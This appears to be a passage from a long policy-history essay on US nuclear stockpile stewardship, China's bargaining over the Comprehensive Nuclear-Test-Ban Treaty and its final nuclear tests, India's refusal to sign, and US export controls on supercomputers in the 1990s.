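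The armed forces were harder to persuade. Reis remembered Pentagon officials objecting that they always tested aeroplanes before flying them. He suggested that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the weapons without tests. Shalikashvili did, and said that someone should ask them again every year. That conversation led to the annual assessment.

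When Clinton announced in August 1995 that the United States would seek a zero-yield treaty, he publicly cited the laboratory directors' assurance that the stewardship programme could maintain the arsenal without tests (Department of Energy, 2017). He later told the Senate that American acceptance of the treaty depended on the programme. He also promised to keep the ability to resume testing, and said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if his defence and energy secretaries could no longer vouch for a vital weapon.

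Issues in Science and Technology's *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, an attack on the programme's 1999 budget proposal, describes the bargain as a "political payoff" for the laboratories' consent. Reis gives a kinder account of the same exchange, in which the laboratories accepted a test ban and the government gave them a large research programme. A Chinese official who suspected that American support for the CTBT was connected to American computers was right to that extent. But Washington built up the computing largely because it had decided to stop testing, and the evidence does not show that it wanted the ban because of the computers.

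The laboratories accepted the bargain, but the Senate did not approve ratification when it took up the treaty in 1999. The former national security advisers Brent Scowcroft and Henry Kissinger and the former CIA director John Deutch wrote to senators at the time that nobody had made the scientific case for maintaining the stockpile indefinitely without tests. Reis and colleagues concede that doubts at that time were "arguably justified".

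The computing plan was a gamble. In 1993 the planners thought they needed machines 10,000 times as fast as the best then available, and a million times as fast as those that weapons designers routinely used. They gave themselves ten years because the last experts with experience of underground tests were about to retire. Computing speed was then doubling roughly every 18 months, which would have made machines a hundred times as fast in a decade, but the plan required a doubling every nine months. The laboratories worked with computer companies on machines that split a calculation among thousands of processors, a technique that is now standard. The goal was 100 trillion calculations a second, and Reis and colleagues report that the programme met its milestones.

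### Machines, lasers and money in 2026

The laboratories' fastest computer is now El Capitan, at Livermore. It can perform 1.8 quintillion calculations a second, 18,000 times the 1990s goal, according to *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026). Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme. El Capitan was the world's fastest machine until June 2026, when a Chinese computer overtook it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). In July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more weapons computers, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos.

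NIF set its record in April 2025, when its lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a target and the resulting fusion released 8.6 megajoules, about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. The United States interprets the CTBT as permitting this, although the treaty would ban a plutonium explosion of the same force.

For fiscal year 2027, Williams asked Congress for $910 million for computing and $914 million for NIF and other fusion experiments. Another $1.5 billion would fund the science behind the assessments, including two new installations for subcritical experiments in Nevada. These sums are part of a research budget of nearly $4.6 billion, up from $3.3 billion in regular funds the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that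 the request had no separate line for nuclear testing.

Research makes up only a sixth of the $27.4 billion requested for nuclear weapons work. Much of the rest would go to factories and production. The request is about six times the late 1990s weapons budget of about $4.5 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Williams told Congress that the NNSA would no longer be solely a scientific stewardship organisation and would concentrate on producing weapons. Congress may not provide the full amount. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $5.7 billion less than the $32.8 billion the agency requested for all its work.

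The United States also shares some of this work with Britain and France. It exchanges weapon design information with Britain under a 1958 agreement, and British scientists have joined American colleagues in subcritical experiments in Nevada. Britain is now developing its next warhead in parallel with an American one, the W93. Cooperation with France is narrower. The two governments agreed in 1996 to exchange information on keeping weapons safe and reliable without tests, and France has built its own giant laser similar to NIF, the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux. The CTBT permits all this because it forbids only help with nuclear explosions.

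### Could the United States design new weapons this way?

American experts argued first about whether old weapons would stay reliable. Les Aspin and other members of Congress asked Livermore for a report by Kidder, and the laboratory agreed only on the condition that Congress also receive a second report by other members of its staff. Kidder's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing warheads, and in rebuilt copies of them, without exploding any.

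The Energy Department disagreed. In 1990 it reported that engineers could probably rebuild most existing weapons, but that it would need at least one nuclear test to certify any type long out of production. The two sides disagreed partly because the department assumed it would add modern safety features to the old designs where necessary, and a changed design is harder to vouch for than a copy. Marsh also points out that certifying a weapon meant stating its explosive force to within a small range, a standard that a warhead can miss and still destroy its target.

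Garwin told the Chinese in 1993 that, for a small stockpile, rebuilding the old design would be cheaper than developing a new one, even if each copy lasted only 10 years and the new design might last 30. He thought the real question was cost, since both stockpiles would be equally reliable. But rebuilding requires a working factory, and the United States had closed its only plant for making pits in quantity, at Rocky Flats in Colorado. This partly explains why the laboratories put so much effort into learning how long the old pits would last.

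In the summer of 1995, JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, finished a study of nuclear testing. The group concluded from the results of more than 1,000 past tests that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it meant to keep. It also judged that very small nuclear explosions would be of limited value. The study helped clear the way for Clinton's zero-yield decision a few days later. Because JASON's reasoning depended on those past results, a state with a much shorter test record could not simply adopt its conclusion.

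Others feared a slow loss of confidence in the weapons. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary and energy secretary, expected confidence to keep falling until stewardship matured around 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. But the laboratories have continued to certify the weapons, and Reis said in 2020 that many of the people who work on them think they are more reliable than when testing stopped. Nobody has exploded one of the weapons to confirm this, so it remains unproven.

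Opponents of nuclear weapons feared the opposite, that stewardship would work too well. In Beijing, Paine had called the design of new weapons by computer the open question. By the late 1990s, he and his colleague Matthew McKinzie at the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the Energy Department was using its last designers with test experience to build three-dimensional simulations for a new generation of designers. They thought these new designers would plausibly use the simulations to change the nuclear parts of American warheads.

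Issues in Science and Technology quotes a passage from the department's own budget documents that lists the "initial design and development of all new weapon designs" among the funded activities. The article also points out that designers had created the whole existing arsenal on computers that would have cost perhaps $10,000 each in 1999. The critics argued that replacing a cracked old part would give at least as much confidence as any amount of computing. They concluded that the enormous new machines made sense only if the laboratories intended to change the designs. They added that India had already cited the American programme as one justification for its own nuclear tests.

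The critics' case was strong on the programme's purpose but weaker on its capabilities. They warned that it would soon give the laboratories far greater design abilities than before the treaty, and that untested innovations would reduce confidence in the stockpile. Both could be true, because a laboratory can design a weapon that its own government would hesitate to trust. But the second warning makes the programme look much less useful for extending the American lead.

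The United States came closest to answering this question in 2005, when Congress told the NNSA to study whether the tools of stewardship could be used to produce a new, highly reliable warhead. Livermore and Los Alamos each drew up a design with help from Sandia, the third laboratory. Congress then declined to pay for further development, so neither design became a weapon that the laboratories had to certify.

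### What has changed in the American arsenal since 1992

The record of actual weapons is firmer evidence than the arguments. The table lists the main changes. Dates for programmes still under way come from Williams's testimony and the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Weapon | What is different | Kind of change | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
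| B61-11 bomb | Nuclear explosive from an older B61 in a hardened case that penetrates the ground | Repackaging | Entered service in 1997 |
| W76-1 submarine warhead | Refurbished W76 | Modification | In service |
| W76-2 submarine warhead | Version of the W76-1 with a much smaller explosion | Modification | In service since about 2020 |
| B61-12 bomb | Refurbished explosive with a guided tail, replacing four older versions | Modification | Production programme finished |
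| B61-13 bomb | More powerful relative of the B61-12 | Modification | In production since 2025 |
| W88 Alt 370 submarine warhead | Upgraded components, including the firing system | Modification | Last unit made in December 2025 |
| W80-4 and W80-5 cruise missile warheads | Refurbished or adapted W80 for new missiles | Modification | First W80-4 due in 2027 |
| W87-1 land-based missile warhead | Based on the W87, with newly made pits | Modification | Production due in the early 2030s |
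| W93 submarine warhead | New warhead with nuclear parts based on tested designs | New warhead, but no publicly known untested nuclear design | Production due from the mid-2030s |

As far as the public record shows, the United States has not deployed a wholly new nuclear explosive since it stopped testing, but it has gained new military options. The B61-11 can attack buried targets, the B61-12 has a guided tail that makes it more accurate, and the W76-2 gives submarines a less powerful weapon. In 1993, Marsh recommended a similar approach of building new missiles and aircraft around existing warheads without changing the nuclear explosive.

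Simulation contributed more to some of these changes than to others. The B61-11 entered service when the new computers had barely begun to arrive, and its main new feature was a case that engineers could test by dropping it. The later refurbishments relied more on stewardship, because the laboratories had to show that aged pits and replacement materials would still work together. The B61-12 gets its accuracy from its tail, which has no nuclear parts, so engineers could also test it in flight.

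The W93 is the hardest warhead to classify. It is the first American warhead since the Cold War to get a new number, and the government plans to certify it without a nuclear test. Officials say that its key nuclear parts will be based on designs that the country has deployed or tested. If so, the laboratories will still be working close to what past tests covered. Outsiders can't judge how close, because the details are secret.

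Plans made in 2026 go further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, finds hints of three novel weapons in the NNSA's budget request, including an air-delivered one that is probably a modern bomb for attacking bunkers. The agency intends to demonstrate novel systems within two years and have them ready for the armed forces within another two. None of this shows that the nuclear explosives would be new, since a novel weapon may again be an old explosive in a different body.

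The NNSA also wants to use AI to improve warhead designs. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, writes that a government programme linking AI with the laboratories' supercomputers and secret data will be used for this. The first demonstration was Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. Scientists designed it with a commercial AI model, partly on El Capitan, and 3D-printed it. Engineers can test such a vehicle by flying it, but they could check a new primary designed the same way only against laboratory experiments and data from the explosions of 1945 to 1992.

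## How did the concern shape China's bargaining, and why did China sign?

When the treaty talks opened in Geneva in January 1994, the United States had stopped testing and was starting to fund a replacement for it. China had conducted 39 tests and wanted more. The fear that a ban would freeze the American lead influenced China's timetable more than it influenced the treaty's wording, and it did not keep China from signing.

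### Time for more tests

On 5 October 1993, before the talks began, China exploded a nuclear device and promised to work for a treaty "no later than 1996". Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel who worked on arms control for the Chinese military and was a member of its delegation in Geneva, recalls the promise in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (Zou 1998).

Chinese delegates in Geneva often repeated the 1996 date and made clear that they also meant no earlier than that, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a detailed history of the negotiations. Rebecca Johnson reported on the talks for a group of British organisations. She had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban, so she is not neutral about attempts to delay one, but she also interviewed several of the main negotiators, including Sha Zukang.

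Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the negotiating committee in 1994, wanted a test ban treaty by April 1995, when NPT members were due to decide whether to extend the NPT. Until then, the states without nuclear weapons had some leverage over the nuclear powers. Marín Bosch planned to replace the delegations' competing proposals with a clean draft of his own. France and Britain attacked the idea, China opposed it with more restraint, and he dropped it. Delegates got a 93-page compilation of rival wordings instead. From then on they aimed for September 1996, the target date in the American law of 1992.

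The Acronym Institute, which Johnson co-founded, said China opposed finishing the treaty sooner because it wanted to keep testing. The delay helped Chinese weapons designers, since four of China's 45 tests took place after April 1995. France also contributed to the delay. Its government wanted to keep its options open until a presidential election in May 1995, and according to reports from Geneva, the French ambassador threatened to leave the talks over Marín Bosch's draft.

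### What China asked for in Geneva

For the first 18 months the five nuclear powers argued in private about how small an explosion had to be for the treaty to allow it. According to reports that Johnson collected, the United States wanted a limit equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China refused to name a figure, but the others understood that it would want perhaps 500 tons if there had to be a limit. Except for Britain, which could rely on American help, the states with fewer past tests wanted higher limits, because tiny explosions are most useful to experienced laboratories.

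China instead proposed banning any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", however little, but exempting explosions for peaceful purposes. In its first major statement at the talks, it asked for precise wording with no loopholes. Johnson explains that China worried that the more technologically advanced nuclear powers would use loopholes for "further development and improvement of nuclear weapons". In her account, this is the closest China came in the talks to claiming that the leader could keep advancing under a ban. But the argument over wording was about small nuclear explosions, and China did not extend it to computers.

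Together, the two parts of the proposal would have favored a late starter like China. A strict ban on weapon tests would have denied the Americans and Russians the small explosions they could use best. The exemption would have allowed full-sized explosions, which China needed more, and Chinese designers could have learned from them whatever their stated purpose.

Sha defended the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions on economic grounds. He said China "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology" because it was a populous country short of energy and minerals. The Soviet Union and the United States had abandoned their programmes after finding few economic benefits and a good deal of environmental damage. China offered to restrict peaceful explosions to the five nuclear powers, under strict international monitoring. India then proposed an amendment to include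 any state that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, as India said it had in 1974. Johnson thinks India did this partly to cause trouble for China.

Few other governments supported the exemption for peaceful explosions. At the NPT conference in 1995, Australia argued in a paper co-sponsored by 41 states that nobody had demonstrated any benefit from such explosions. China got some sentences removed and accepted the rest of the paper. Most delegates in Geneva had assumed that China's demand was a bargaining chip, but they began to doubt this as China kept devoting effort and prestige to it. In February 1996 Iran suggested a compromise under which four-fifths of the treaty's members would have to approve each peaceful explosion.

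Gill and Medeiros report that China announced in early June 1996 that it would stop testing after one more explosion, and that it dropped its main objections to the treaty soon afterwards. Instead of an exemption for peaceful explosions, it got only a review clause in Article VIII that was easy to block. Gill and Medeiros think China's positions on peaceful explosions and inspections had probably already served to stall the talks while it kept testing. The timing fits this explanation, but by then every delegation was under pressure to make concessions so that the treaty would be ready in 1996.

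China got most of what it had asked for on weapon tests. The United States and France accepted a zero-yield treaty in August 1995, and Britain followed in September. By the end of March 1996, China had agreed to replace its own phrase about releasing nuclear energy with Australia's wording, because the other powers now seemed to read that wording as zero yield too. Russia formally accepted zero yield in May. The zero-yield standard closed the loophole for small explosions, but the American government had already concluded that its laboratories could manage without them.

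China also tried to limit the role of *national technical means*, the satellites, seismometers and other intelligence equipment that a state operates for itself. The United States had far more of these than China. If governments could use such data to demand an inspection, Washington could accuse China on evidence that Chinese experts could not check, as one of them had complained to American visitors in Beijing in 1993. China, India and Pakistan opposed giving such data a place in the treaty. China also wanted the treaty's shared monitoring network to include satellites, which would have given every member the same information. Russia and others worried about the network's cost, and in March 1996 Sha signalled that China would reconsider.

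Zou says that inspections were one of two issues on which China held firm until late in the talks, and that China feared the procedure would be abused. An inspection is riskier for China than for the United States, because China relies partly on secrecy to protect its small arsenal from attack. The outcome was mixed for China. Under Article IV of the treaty, a government may base its request on national technical means as well as on the shared network, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must vote for the inspection, four more than a simple majority. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on aerospace power and strategy, Sha was still dissatisfied after the treaty's adoption that it gave national data the same standing as the network's.

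The other late issue was entry into force. China insisted that the treaty take full effect only once every state able to test had joined, meaning the five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. This rule made sense for a late starter because it would prevent the treaty from binding China fully while India remained free to test or the United States stayed outside. China got this condition through the list of 44 states, which includes all eight.

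China's remaining request was for the treaty to refer to a promise by all nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against states that have none. Such a promise would have made an American lead in warheads matter less, because the United States could have used its better arsenal only in reply to a nuclear attack. The final text does not include this reference, and CAPSS lists the omission among Sha's disappointments.

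Indonesia, not China, asked for limits on simulation. It argued in 1994 that the treaty should also cover tests by supercomputer, and in 1995 it formally proposed a ban on all nuclear weapon testing, explosive or not. In November 1995 the US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments, and Johnson names Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka as their leading critics. If Chinese leaders had believed that American computers were the main danger, they would have had an obvious reason to support Indonesia's proposal. But a ban on simulation would also have hurt China's own laboratories. Zou writes that China would keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing, which it could hardly do if the treaty had banned the substitutes for tests.

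Marín Bosch, a Mexican diplomat who wanted nuclear disarmament, made the general complaint more sharply than any Chinese delegate whom Johnson quotes. Early in 1995, when he was no longer chairman, he said that technologically advanced countries discard a weapon or activity when they can do without it, and then "move to ban that weapon or activity for the rest of the world".

### The argument in Beijing

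Gill and Medeiros describe a split over the treaty between the armed forces and weapons laboratories, which said that China was "not technically ready" to sign, and the Foreign Ministry, which wanted to sign anyway. Some individuals did not fit this division. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally, and called the American demand to ban all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". Zou, a serving officer, had written two years earlier that a test ban was "an inevitable development".

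The Foreign Ministry argued mainly that obstructing the treaty would damage China's image as a responsible great power and leave its diplomats less room for manoeuvre. It also expected signing to show good faith under the NPT, which commits the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and to strengthen the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The ministry thought signing might encourage further American and Russian nuclear cuts, and would help create the peaceful surroundings that China needed for economic growth.

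Gill and Medeiros took several of these points from Sun Xiangli's 1997 paper, *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*. Sun compared how mature each nuclear power's programme was and how well each had prepared to stop testing, and concluded that a ban would constrain China more than the others. Stockpile stewardship probably influenced this judgement, since it was the largest preparation any state had made. To ease China's concerns, Sun recommended deeper arms cuts by the main nuclear powers, a promise by all of them not to use nuclear weapons first, and continued respect for the 1972 treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences. None of these measures would have restricted computing or laboratory experiments.

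The laboratories could therefore be right about the technical disadvantages of signing, and the ministry could also be right that China should accept them. The leadership sided with the ministry and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing. Senior officials consistently said that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, which leads Gill and Medeiros to suspect that the leadership had decided in principle, by 1993 or earlier, to sign.

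They add that the leaders may have made this decision believing that China could go on testing after 1996, either until the treaty entered into force or by calling the explosions peaceful. If so, the weapons scientists lost more in 1996 than they had expected. Much of this account comes from interviews in Beijing after the Foreign Ministry had won, when it had reason to present the decision as a victory for good diplomacy. Sha, who led the talks in Geneva, had been especially active in putting the ministry's case to the military leadership.

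### The last six tests

The weapons scientists lost the argument over signing, but they got more tests before China signed. China tested on six dates in the 25 months from June 1994 to July 1996, about twice its long-run average of 2.95 for a period of that length. Gill and Medeiros see this as a sign of urgency. But China had tested at almost the same rate between 1975 and 1978, with nine tests in 38 months. Medalia's 1997 report for the US Congress, *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development*, found that testing in the 1990s was well within the historical range.

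China tested in the middle of negotiations for a ban, when most of the other powers had stopped, and accepted the diplomatic harm. This is better evidence of urgency than Gill and Medeiros's further claim that China had never before tested in July or August, outside its usual seasons. A list of the tests in Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (2008) includes one on 16 August 1990.

Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer and secretary of the Air Force, based his list on what Chinese scientists told Danny Stillman, an intelligence official from Los Alamos who visited their laboratories. CAEP's leaders later confirmed the results to Reed.

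| Date | Force in kilotons | Purpose, according to Reed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1994 | 50 | Safety and reliability |
| 7 October 1994 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 15 May 1995 | 140 | Safety and reliability |
| 17 August 1995 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 8 June 1996 | 5 and 90 | Two devices fired together, probably with safer explosives |
| 29 July 1996 | 10 | Possibly a final test of safer explosives |

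The explosive force of the tests is uncertain. Johnson puts the May 1995 test at 85 to 110 kilotons. Sources also disagree about the tests' purposes. Reed reports, from several Chinese sources, that China finished developing its stockpile with a test in September 1992, and that later tests dealt with engineering, safety and reliability. Medalia believed the whole series from 1992 to 1996 was meant to produce small, light warheads for new missiles.

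China published almost nothing about its programme, so Medalia argued indirectly, starting from the military value of a lighter warhead. On the American Trident II missile, every 100 kilograms removed from the load adds roughly 370 kilometres of range. A lighter warhead also fits on a smaller missile, which soldiers can move along more roads and hide in more places. China was then developing the DF-31, a mobile missile with a range of 8,000 kilometres, and a related missile for submarines. Each would carry about 700 kilograms.

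Medalia then looked at where the tests took place. The Americans had used horizontal tunnels mainly to study how explosions affect equipment, and cheaper vertical shafts to develop weapons. Seven of China's nine underground tests in the 1990s were in the eastern part of the test site, where specialists thought China used vertical shafts. Tests below about 100 kilotons also became more powerful after 1992, as one would expect if designers had moved from testing primaries to testing whole warheads. But this reasoning assumes that China followed the same practices as the Americans.

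The two accounts can be reconciled, because a safety test can also be a test of a new warhead. A designer who changes the explosive in a primary has to find out whether the primary still works. Reed lists the September 1992 explosion as the first with a sophisticated new primary, and links it to the next test, in October 1993, the first to use insensitive high explosive. The October 1993 test also fits what Chen Xueyin had told the American visitors in Beijing four months earlier, that China was working on safer explosives and needed only a few more tests. But Chinese scientists had reason to describe the last tests to foreigners as harmless maintenance, and outsiders still cannot say how much of the new warhead's design was settled before 1994.

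China carried out its last acknowledged test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium starting the next day. In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), the government described the decision as a response to the appeal of states without nuclear weapons and a step towards disarmament, and said that China now had "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". It also thanked the scientists, workers and soldiers of the weapons programme at unusual length, which Gill and Medeiros interpret as an attempt to console those who had wanted to continue testing.

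The statement ended with five appeals to other countries:

- to give up nuclear deterrence and make deep cuts in the largest arsenals
- to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or against states that have none
- to bring home nuclear weapons stationed abroad and respect nuclear-weapon-free zones
- not to develop space weapons or destabilising missile defences
- to negotiate a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons

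China's appeals cover most of what it feared from a stronger nuclear power, including missile defence, but do not mention simulation or laboratory experiments. China was about to give up testing, so the appeals were a good opportunity to object to the American substitute for it. The omission proves little by itself, because diplomatic statements leave out many things, but China had also made no proposal against simulation in the talks.

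### Why did China sign?

One common explanation is that other countries pressured China into signing. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only state still testing. Officials and protesters in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about pollution from the Chinese test site near their borders. President Jiang Zemin said in July 1996 that China understood their concerns, though he denied there was any evidence of harm.

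Japan withheld some of its aid to China over the nuclear tests. It suspended the grant portion after the May 1995 test, and in August, when China tested again, it froze government grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought that China cancelled a test that autumn to protect its aid, a suggestion based partly on a Russian news agency's report. After the July 1996 test, Japan also considered stopping its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but took no action. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a loan package of about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan announced that it would restore the grants.

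The dates make it unlikely that the aid freeze led China to sign. China tested in August 1995, after it had already lost some of the grants, and twice more in 1996. Gill and Medeiros themselves estimate that China had probably decided to sign in principle by 1993, before Japan froze anything. Pressure did affect the timing of individual tests. Johnson reports that China had planned its May 1995 test for early in the month, during the NPT conference, and that diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed to have persuaded it to wait. The conference closed on 12 May, and China tested on 15 May. The threat to the loans may have discouraged China from resuming tests after July 1996, but no source shows that Chinese leaders considered it.

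Another explanation is that China signed because its new warhead was finished. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 commentary in The Japan Times, assumed that China expected a technical breakthrough that would let it suspend testing, and treated press reports about William Perry's visit to Beijing as a clue. Gill and Medeiros also think that China was further along than Western analysts had realised. In 1999 the Chinese government said it had mastered the design of neutron bombs and miniaturised weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, but it was then rejecting an accusation that it had stolen American designs, so it had good reason to claim early success. Reed's Chinese sources, who said that stockpile development ended in September 1992, also had a reputation to defend.

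Even so, the timing supports this explanation. China offered to stop only when it had one test left, and it made its main concessions in Geneva around the same time. If its scientists had still needed a long series of tests, signing would have meant giving up a much more valuable programme. A finished warhead meant that China could sign without giving up much, but it does not explain why China wanted to sign, since a state that needs no more tests can simply stop without accepting inspections or a permanent ban.

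One explanation is that China signed to protect its reputation. Zou says that China's long-standing support for abolishing nuclear weapons was one of the major reasons it wanted an early treaty. Zou also cites China's wish to follow the trend of the modern world and its need for a peaceful environment while it put economic growth ahead of military spending. Zou writes that China was not entirely satisfied with the text but accepted it as the best achievable result. Zou was an official participant explaining the decision to foreign readers, and this account makes the decision sound smoother than the dispute in Beijing suggests. But it agrees with Gill and Medeiros's interviews on the main point, that the leaders put China's standing and economy above the advantages of further tests.

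Reputation is probably the best explanation for why China signed, while the timing of its last test is better explained by the needs of its test programme. The scientists, who feared falling behind, gained more than two years of testing during the negotiations. They did not gain a permanent way to continue, because the leaders thought an adequate arsenal was enough. Zou connects the decision with China's policy of using nuclear weapons only in self-defence and never first. That policy requires warheads that could survive an attack and strike back, which is less demanding than matching the United States.

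### Why India refused

India objected to the treaty more strongly than China did, and its objections were much closer to the claim that rich laboratories would keep advancing under a ban. In October 1995 Atal Behari Vajpayee, who later became prime minister, told a UN committee that using innovative technology to develop or refine warheads after a test ban would violate its spirit. That June, India had proposed wording that would have prohibited "any release of nuclear energy" caused by compressing nuclear material, whether with explosives or by other means. Taken literally, this would have banned laser fusion experiments like those planned for the National Ignition Facility, although India was interested in developing the same technology.

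In January 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, presented papers in which India asked for an explicit ban on improving nuclear weapons and demanded that the treaty enter into force only once the nuclear powers had committed to disarming within ten years. Johnson writes that many negotiators took this as preparation for a refusal. The nuclear powers were certain to reject the timetable, and India had surprised its allies by making it a condition of the treaty instead of a statement of purpose in the preamble. At the end of 1995 American intelligence had also seen signs that India was preparing a nuclear test, which the Indian prime minister apparently called off.

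India therefore had a motive for raising the laboratory issue besides concern about laboratories. It had exploded one device, in 1974, and wanted to keep the option of building an arsenal. Its objection still had a basis, since the treaty does not ban weapons research by computer and laser. But this motive suggests that India's position depended more on its own short test record than on the quality of American computers.

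A test ban would have hurt India far more than China. China had conducted 45 tests, had finished or nearly finished a new warhead, and was recognised under the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state. By signing, it accepted a permanent disadvantage against the United States but helped to preserve its advantage over Asian neighbours with little or no testing experience, such as India and Japan. The Foreign Ministry's argument that the treaty would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons was partly an argument for this advantage. India blocked agreement on the treaty in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it. India tested again in May 1998, less than two years after China signed.

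## Could China obtain or build the same computing power?

From July 1996 China, like the United States, had to maintain its warheads without exploding any. Simulation could widen the American lead only if China lacked something the work required, and in the mid-1990s it lacked fast computers. The United States and Japan made the best computers, and the US government decided which American ones China could buy.

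### Did the United States offer to share its methods?

Accounts differ on what William Perry proposed when he raised simulation with Chinese officials in Beijing in October 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China to Share Details of Military Plans* reported "an offer to share computer technology that simulates nuclear testing" and counted it among the visit's more dramatic proposals. Perry was more cautious, telling reporters that the two sides had discussed "the possibility of exchanging information in that field" and that he favoured this as far as they could do it "without compromising security". Such an exchange could cover anything from published methods to weapons software, but Perry did not promise software or machines in the remarks the newspaper quoted.

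In a stronger version of the story, Perry offered the technology in return for China's signature on the CTBT. This version comes from the 1999 commentary in The Japan Times, whose writer was recalling a New York Times report from five years earlier. Neither Los Angeles Times article mentions such a condition, and Washington had little reason to set one. China had already promised to work for a treaty by 1996, and in the week of Perry's visit a Foreign Ministry official said that China had made "a political decision" not to test after signing. Perry did want China to stop testing sooner, so if he had a trade in mind, he probably wanted that in return.

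There is no evidence that the United States handed over any simulation technology as a result. But it probably would not have discussed sharing the technology if it saw simulation only as a way to pull ahead of China.

### What the weapons laboratories exchanged

American and Chinese weapons scientists were already talking to each other. The fullest account is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and argued for these contacts at the time, so he is inclined to see their value.

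In February 1994 Hu Side of CAEP and General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the military's science commission, toured the three American weapons laboratories. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site, but the Department of Energy refused. In October, two weeks before Perry's visit, Hecker took four colleagues to CAEP's main site at Mianyang in Sichuan, where one of them gave a talk on stockpile stewardship. The Chinese replied that they were working out a similar approach for when they could no longer test. CAEP exploded a device at its desert test site that same week, though Hecker did not know it at the time.

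Hecker found the laboratories at Mianyang "quite primitive" and the computing at IAPCM at an early stage. But his hosts had closely followed what the Americans, Russians and French planned to build once testing ended. They gave him a list of eight subjects for joint work, including computational physics, shock waves and laser fusion, which are among the main sciences of stewardship.

Washington approved very little of this. The State Department restricted the programme to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping nuclear materials secure, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The high point was a week in Beijing in June 1998, when the two sides demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. As far as Hecker's account shows, China therefore got no simulation technology from the official programme.

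Hecker thinks that Chinese scientists learned from their visits how American laboratories work. He adds that Chinese researchers who came home from Western universities over the next two decades brought the habit of checking computer codes systematically against experiments. If he is right, part of what China needed was know-how that export controls on computers did not block.

The exchanges ended in 1999, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume the exchanges, preferably with basic science. Hu said that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear materials and that CAEP's main job was stewardship. But General Qian first wanted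 a letter from the US government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the Obama administration did not write the letter either.

By then China also had a partner in Russia. In May 1993 scientists from one of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure gauges of a kind used in weapons research. Hecker finds from Russian sources that the two countries' weapons scientists have worked together ever since, mostly on scientific subjects relevant to nuclear weapons. He does not report that Russia gave China records of its 715 tests, which would have been far more valuable than help with gauges.

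### American controls on supercomputers

American export rules in the 1990s measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1988 a company needed a licence to send most countries anything faster than 12.5 MTOPS. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and the government kept raising the limit. From January 1996 a company could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China without a licence, but needed one to sell anything above 2,000 MTOPS to military or nuclear buyers. The government could also block the sale of a computer of any speed if the sale would help a nuclear weapons programme.

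The Wisconsin Project, a research group that wanted strict controls, reported in 1995 that the Commerce Department and Perry favoured looser rules, while the State and Energy Departments and the arms control agency opposed them. Among other arguments, opponents cited the coming test ban. A government weapons expert asked the group why the United States should make it easier for Russia and China to maintain their stockpiles.

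Supporters of looser computer controls made a mostly practical case, arguing that the controls could slow a weapons laboratory down but not stop it. A Stanford University study for the government concluded in 1995 that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be available worldwide by 1997, whatever Washington did. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that, with six months to a year of work, users could link slower processors to match a single 20,000-MTOPS machine on some problems. The institute also pointed out that someone with too little computing power would run the program for longer or in less detail.

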